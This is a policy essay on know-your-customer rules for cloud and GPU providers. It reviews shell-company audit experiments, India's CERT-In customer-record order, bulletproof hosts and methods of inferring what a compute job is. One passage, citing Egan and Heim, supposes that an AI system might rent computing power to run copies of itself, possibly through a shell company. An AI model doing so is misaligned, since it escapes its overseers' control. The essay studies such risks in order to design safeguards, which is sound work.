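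Official assessments poorly predicted which countries had careful agents. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared 2,161 of the requests with the Financial Action Task Force's grades for three relevant standards. Grades for two of the standards did not predict agents' behavior, and grades for the third explained less than 4 percent of the differences. An index of countries' actual laws in 2010 did better, explaining about 17 percent, though the United States was the most important exception. Whether a country such as Malaysia has legislation would therefore be only weak evidence of whether its cloud providers know their customers.

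The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity papers required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Agents refused more often, but those willing to sell asked for less identification. The two groups of agents were different, so the small increase in anonymous offers may mean nothing, but it is still hard to see any improvement. The main reform of the period, public registers of company owners, usually involved no verification, according to Findley and colleagues; the British register, for example, had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

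Agents also paid little attention to who was asking, although international rules call for closer checks on risky customers. In Zimmerman's table for agents outside the United States, 16 percent of replies to an ordinary customer offered an anonymous company, compared with 19 percent for a customer who worked in government procurement in a notoriously corrupt country. The share fell to 13 percent for a customer with apparent links to terrorism, and fewer agents replied at all. Telling agents about the international rules made no clear difference. Among American agents, mentioning the tax authority that could punish them reduced anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails.

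Banks have decades more experience with customer checks than cloud providers, but they did little better. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a follow-up in which the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. A customer's risk made almost no difference to whether it could get an account, though signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Banks that worried about a customer tended to turn it away instead of asking questions. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't say that it had to be the real owner's, so an official could read those banks' files and conclude that they had carried out their checks.

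Nominees, who appear in a company's records as director or shareholder on behalf of somebody else, make the problem worse. Most are legal and harmless. But Nielson and Sharman (2022) report in *Signatures for Sale* that 14 percent of the agents willing to do business in the later experiments suggested a nominee without being asked, often to hide the owner. They note that nominee arrangements usually cross several borders, while each country's regulator looks only at its own companies. The company that held the Malaysian lease of 2025 also had local directors.

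The experiment applies best to small orders. Renting a few servers for a few days is much like buying a shell company, because a stranger writes by email, the sum is modest and the seller loses little if the customer turns out to be a criminal. A provider that leases out a large cluster, for example for three years and $158 million, negotiates for months and wants to know that the customer can pay. It also has more to lose than the agents in the experiment, who rarely faced any penalty, because an American sanction could end its supply of chips.

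There are also far fewer large providers. If only 20 companies could supply 1,000 B200s and each were as likely to be careless as a company agent, there would still be an 84 percent chance that at least one was careless. But officials could inspect each of the 20, which they could not do with thousands of small providers.

### India's customer records

India has tried customer records on cloud providers themselves. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers and virtual private network (VPN) services to register their customers. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) list what they must record:

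- validated names, addresses and contact numbers
- the dates of hire and the customer's purpose
- the IP addresses the customer received, and the email and IP address used to sign up
- the "ownership pattern" of the customer

Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves and hand over information when CERT-In demands it. Like the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the order requires identity checks no matter how much computing power a customer rents. It also covers ownership and purpose, which the US rule of November 2026 covers only in part. But providers do not have to refuse anyone or report a suspicious customer on their own initiative.

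The VPN companies reacted first. A record of users' names defeats much of the purpose of a VPN. ExpressVPN announced on June 2 that it was removing its Indian servers, according to The Hacker News' *ExpressVPN Removes Servers in India After Refusing to Comply with Government Order* (2022). Surfshark followed within days, and NordVPN planned to shut down its Indian servers on June 26, according to its *What CERT-in wants*. TechRadar reported that Hide.me and Proton VPN also pulled out.

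Indian customers had to change very little. ExpressVPN replaced its Indian servers with ones in Singapore and the United Kingdom that gave users an Indian IP address, and Business Standard reported that Surfshark did the same from Singapore and London. NordVPN told customers that its service in India would otherwise run as usual. The order was meant to let officials identify users, but it led companies to move their servers out of the country. Some of these companies were still gaining Indian customers four years later. When the government restricted the messaging app Telegram in June 2026 over exam fraud, downloads from Apple's Indian store rose by 113 percent for Proton VPN and 41 percent for NordVPN, according to The Free Press Journal.

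The government made some concessions. Inc42's *After ExpressVPN And Surfshark, NordVPN To Remove Servers From India* reports that CERT-In exempted corporate VPNs. CERT-In (2022) then gave small firms more time to comply, and gave all providers more time to validate customers' names and addresses. Lele (2022), in *Cert-In extends deadline for VPN cybersecurity norms till Sept 25*, gives the new date as September 25 and presents the delay as a response to the departures.

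Small Indian companies couldn't leave so easily. SnTHostings, which sells web hosting, virtual servers and VPN access, challenged the order in the Delhi High Court in September 2022. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting’s challenge to legality of CERT-In’s Directions* describes the order as an "existential crisis" for the company. SnTHostings argued that the order violated its right to trade and its users' right to privacy, and that CERT-In had no power to issue it. A foreign competitor could serve the same customers from Singapore without collecting the required data, so the order mostly burdened firms that stayed within reach of the law.

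The government replied that total anonymity would let criminals cause havoc and that "only the unscrupulous elements" would be wary of giving basic identity information (quoted in MediaNama, 2022). That is a poor answer to the privacy objection, because lawful customers also have reasons to keep their names off such lists. A journalist may be protecting a source, and a company may not want rivals to learn how much computing power it is renting. Thieves may also target the names and addresses, which are stored for five years. Singh (2022), in an assessment for the Internet Society, objected more to other parts of the order, particularly the requirements that every organization keep its system logs for 180 days and set its clocks by the government's.

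Enforcement seems to have been light. According to MediaNama, CERT-In said that companies did not have to submit proof of compliance and that it "has not sought status of compliance from all the entities". In an April 2023 reply, which appears in a document on Indian Kanoon, the agency said it had sent no specific notices about the order's requirement to give it information on demand. Then, in October 2024, the Home Ministry told Google and Apple to remove several VPN apps from their stores, according to Madhyamam's *Google and Apple remove popular VPN apps from India amid regulatory crackdown*. Republic World's *Government Reportedly Bans Several VPN Apps From Play Store, App Store* (2025) names Hide.me, PrivadoVPN and an app from the American company Cloudflare among them. But the download figures for 2026 show that other services that had left India were still in the stores.

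Nobody outside the government can say whether the records have helped to catch anyone, because India exempted CERT-In from most of its freedom of information law in November 2023. The Pioneer's *Ministry refuses to disclose notes on deliberations to grant CERT-IN exemption* (2024) reports that officials then refused to release the files explaining the exemption. The Indian case is good evidence of how providers react to a customer-record rule, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the rule works.

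VPN companies are an extreme case, because they sell secrecy and can replace a server in another country within weeks. The big American cloud companies stayed in India and kept building there. An AI data center with 70 megawatts of equipment can't move in 60 days either, but a customer training a model doesn't need the chips nearby and can rent its next cluster in a country that doesn't require customer records. The provider can build its next site there too. A rule like India's would probably push AI computing abroad much more slowly than it did VPN servers, and mostly through new contracts and new buildings.

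### Web hosts that tolerate abuse

Web hosting resembles GPU rental more closely than VPNs do, because a host rents machines to strangers and seldom looks at what they run. Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, and criminals call them "bulletproof". Security researchers have studied these hosts for years.

The best-known case supports the idea that abuse is concentrated at a few hosts. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several large networks of infected computers used to send spam. When its network suppliers disconnected it in November 2008, spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately. Spam returned to roughly its old level within months because the spammers had found other hosts.

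Concentration is harder to interpret in ordinary data. In the 2018 paper *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues modeled the number of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) at 45,358 hosting providers. Structural factors, mainly the provider's size and type of business, explained 84 percent of the variation, so most of the apparent concentration came from big hosts having more sites of all kinds. The same caution applies to Malaysia's large number of Chinese tenants. Among 105 similar providers that the paper compared more closely, those with higher prices had less abuse.

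One study comes very close to a test of identity checks. In December 2009 the registry for Chinese internet addresses, which end in .cn, began to require paper documents from applicants. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), found that spammers, who had been registering .cn addresses in large numbers, largely stopped using new ones and moved to Russian addresses, which end in .ru. The check greatly reduced abuse of .cn addresses but did much less for people who receive spam. An internet address costs a few dollars and takes minutes to replace, so this is probably close to the largest shift abroad that a check in one country could cause.

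A police seizure in 2018 showed how criminals can reach ordinary hosting companies through resellers. Dutch police took over MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, and researchers led by Arman Noroozian studied its databases. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where merchants offered servers they rented from legitimate hosting companies. Those companies may have checked the merchant without knowing who was using the machine. Resold GPU capacity can hide its users in the same way.

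Sanctions on hosts have had limited effect. The European Union sanctioned a host called Stark Industries in May 2025, and the security company Recorded Future later reported that it had carried on under other names. A large GPU provider would find this harder, because it would also have to keep or replace its building, power contract and supply of spare parts. A small provider with a few dozen older servers has little more to lose than Stark did.

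### What a provider can see besides a name

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could be intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The providers would protect customers' systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those that break the rules.

Egan and Heim add that a rule that applies above a certain amount of computation requires someone to know when a developer exceeds that amount. Governments could also use providers' records to check whether developers keep their voluntary safety promises. Egan and Heim would consider extending the duties to technology companies that train models on their own chips. Checking only cloud customers gives those companies an advantage over developers who rent. They also mention that an AI system might try to rent computing power for its own use, perhaps to run copies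 of itself. A provider that accepts only real legal entities could stop that, unless the system controlled a shell company.

The amount of computation a customer uses is the easiest thing for a provider to measure, because the provider already bills for it. Heim and Egan argue that using this measure therefore involves no loss of privacy, which is true as long as the figures stay with the provider. If the provider shares them with a government, the government learns how large a model a company is training and roughly when it will finish, information that would be valuable to a competitor. Their scheme limits the problem by applying only to the largest customers.

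The purpose of a computation is harder to establish. Chips that train a model work in step, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together, while a finished model is busiest when its users are awake. In the 2024 paper *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Microsoft researchers led by Pratyush Patel found that the company's training clusters ran closer to the limit of their power supply and had larger sudden swings in power use than its clusters serving finished models. MIT researchers have published labeled usage records from a university cluster, and standard machine learning methods could usually identify from them which kind of neural network a job was training.

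Both groups worked under ideal conditions, with detailed readings from every machine and users who had no reason to disguise what they were doing. A customer who wants to mislead a provider can change how a job runs, though this usually slows it down. A provider that rents out bare servers also sees only power use and network traffic, whereas the MIT records came from inside the machines.

Even an accurate method would produce many false alarms, because dishonest customers are rare. Suppose 2,000 customers rent clusters and say they only run finished models, but 10 of them are lying. A method that is right 95 percent of the time would flag nine or ten of the liars and about 100 honest customers, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Providers could reasonably question the 110 or so flagged customers, which is much less work than questioning all 2,000, but a flag alone would not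 justify cutting anyone off.

Telling training from use also wouldn't answer the most important questions, such as what a model is being trained to do. A company that trains a model to predict the weather and one that trains a model to find security flaws may produce similar patterns. The November rule's exception for recommendation systems has the same problem, and a small job that removes a published model's safeguards wouldn't stand out. In such cases the provider has only the customer's own description and what it knows about the customer's owner.

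Spreading work over several providers weakens both kinds of check. Heim and Egan's remedy is to compare customer lists privately, but this relies on names. A customer that rented through four shell companies would appear as four names, and the comparison would find nothing unless every provider had already identified the person behind them. The shell-company experiments suggest that sellers skip this identification step.

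The cost of customer checks falls unevenly on providers. If a basic check of a company's owners takes an employee two hours and costs $150, the cost is negligible for the 1,000-chip lease in the earlier example. But it is 13 percent of the price of renting eight B200s for one day at $6 per chip-hour, and five times the price of renting one chip for five hours. Small providers depend on such orders, so a rule without a threshold would hurt them most, as SnTHostings claimed India's rule did. A threshold would spare them, but it would also exempt small dangerous jobs.

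Researchers could repeat the shell-company experiment on GPU rental firms at little cost. They could ask a few hundred firms for eight B200s for a week and record which documents each one requested. Half of the inquiries could come from a company with a visible owner and half from a newly registered one with a nominee director. With 300 replies, a failure rate like the agents' 22 percent would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The experiment would best start before February 17, 2027, when the November rule's grace period for existing data centers ends, so that researchers could run a second round afterward and see whether the rule had changed anything.
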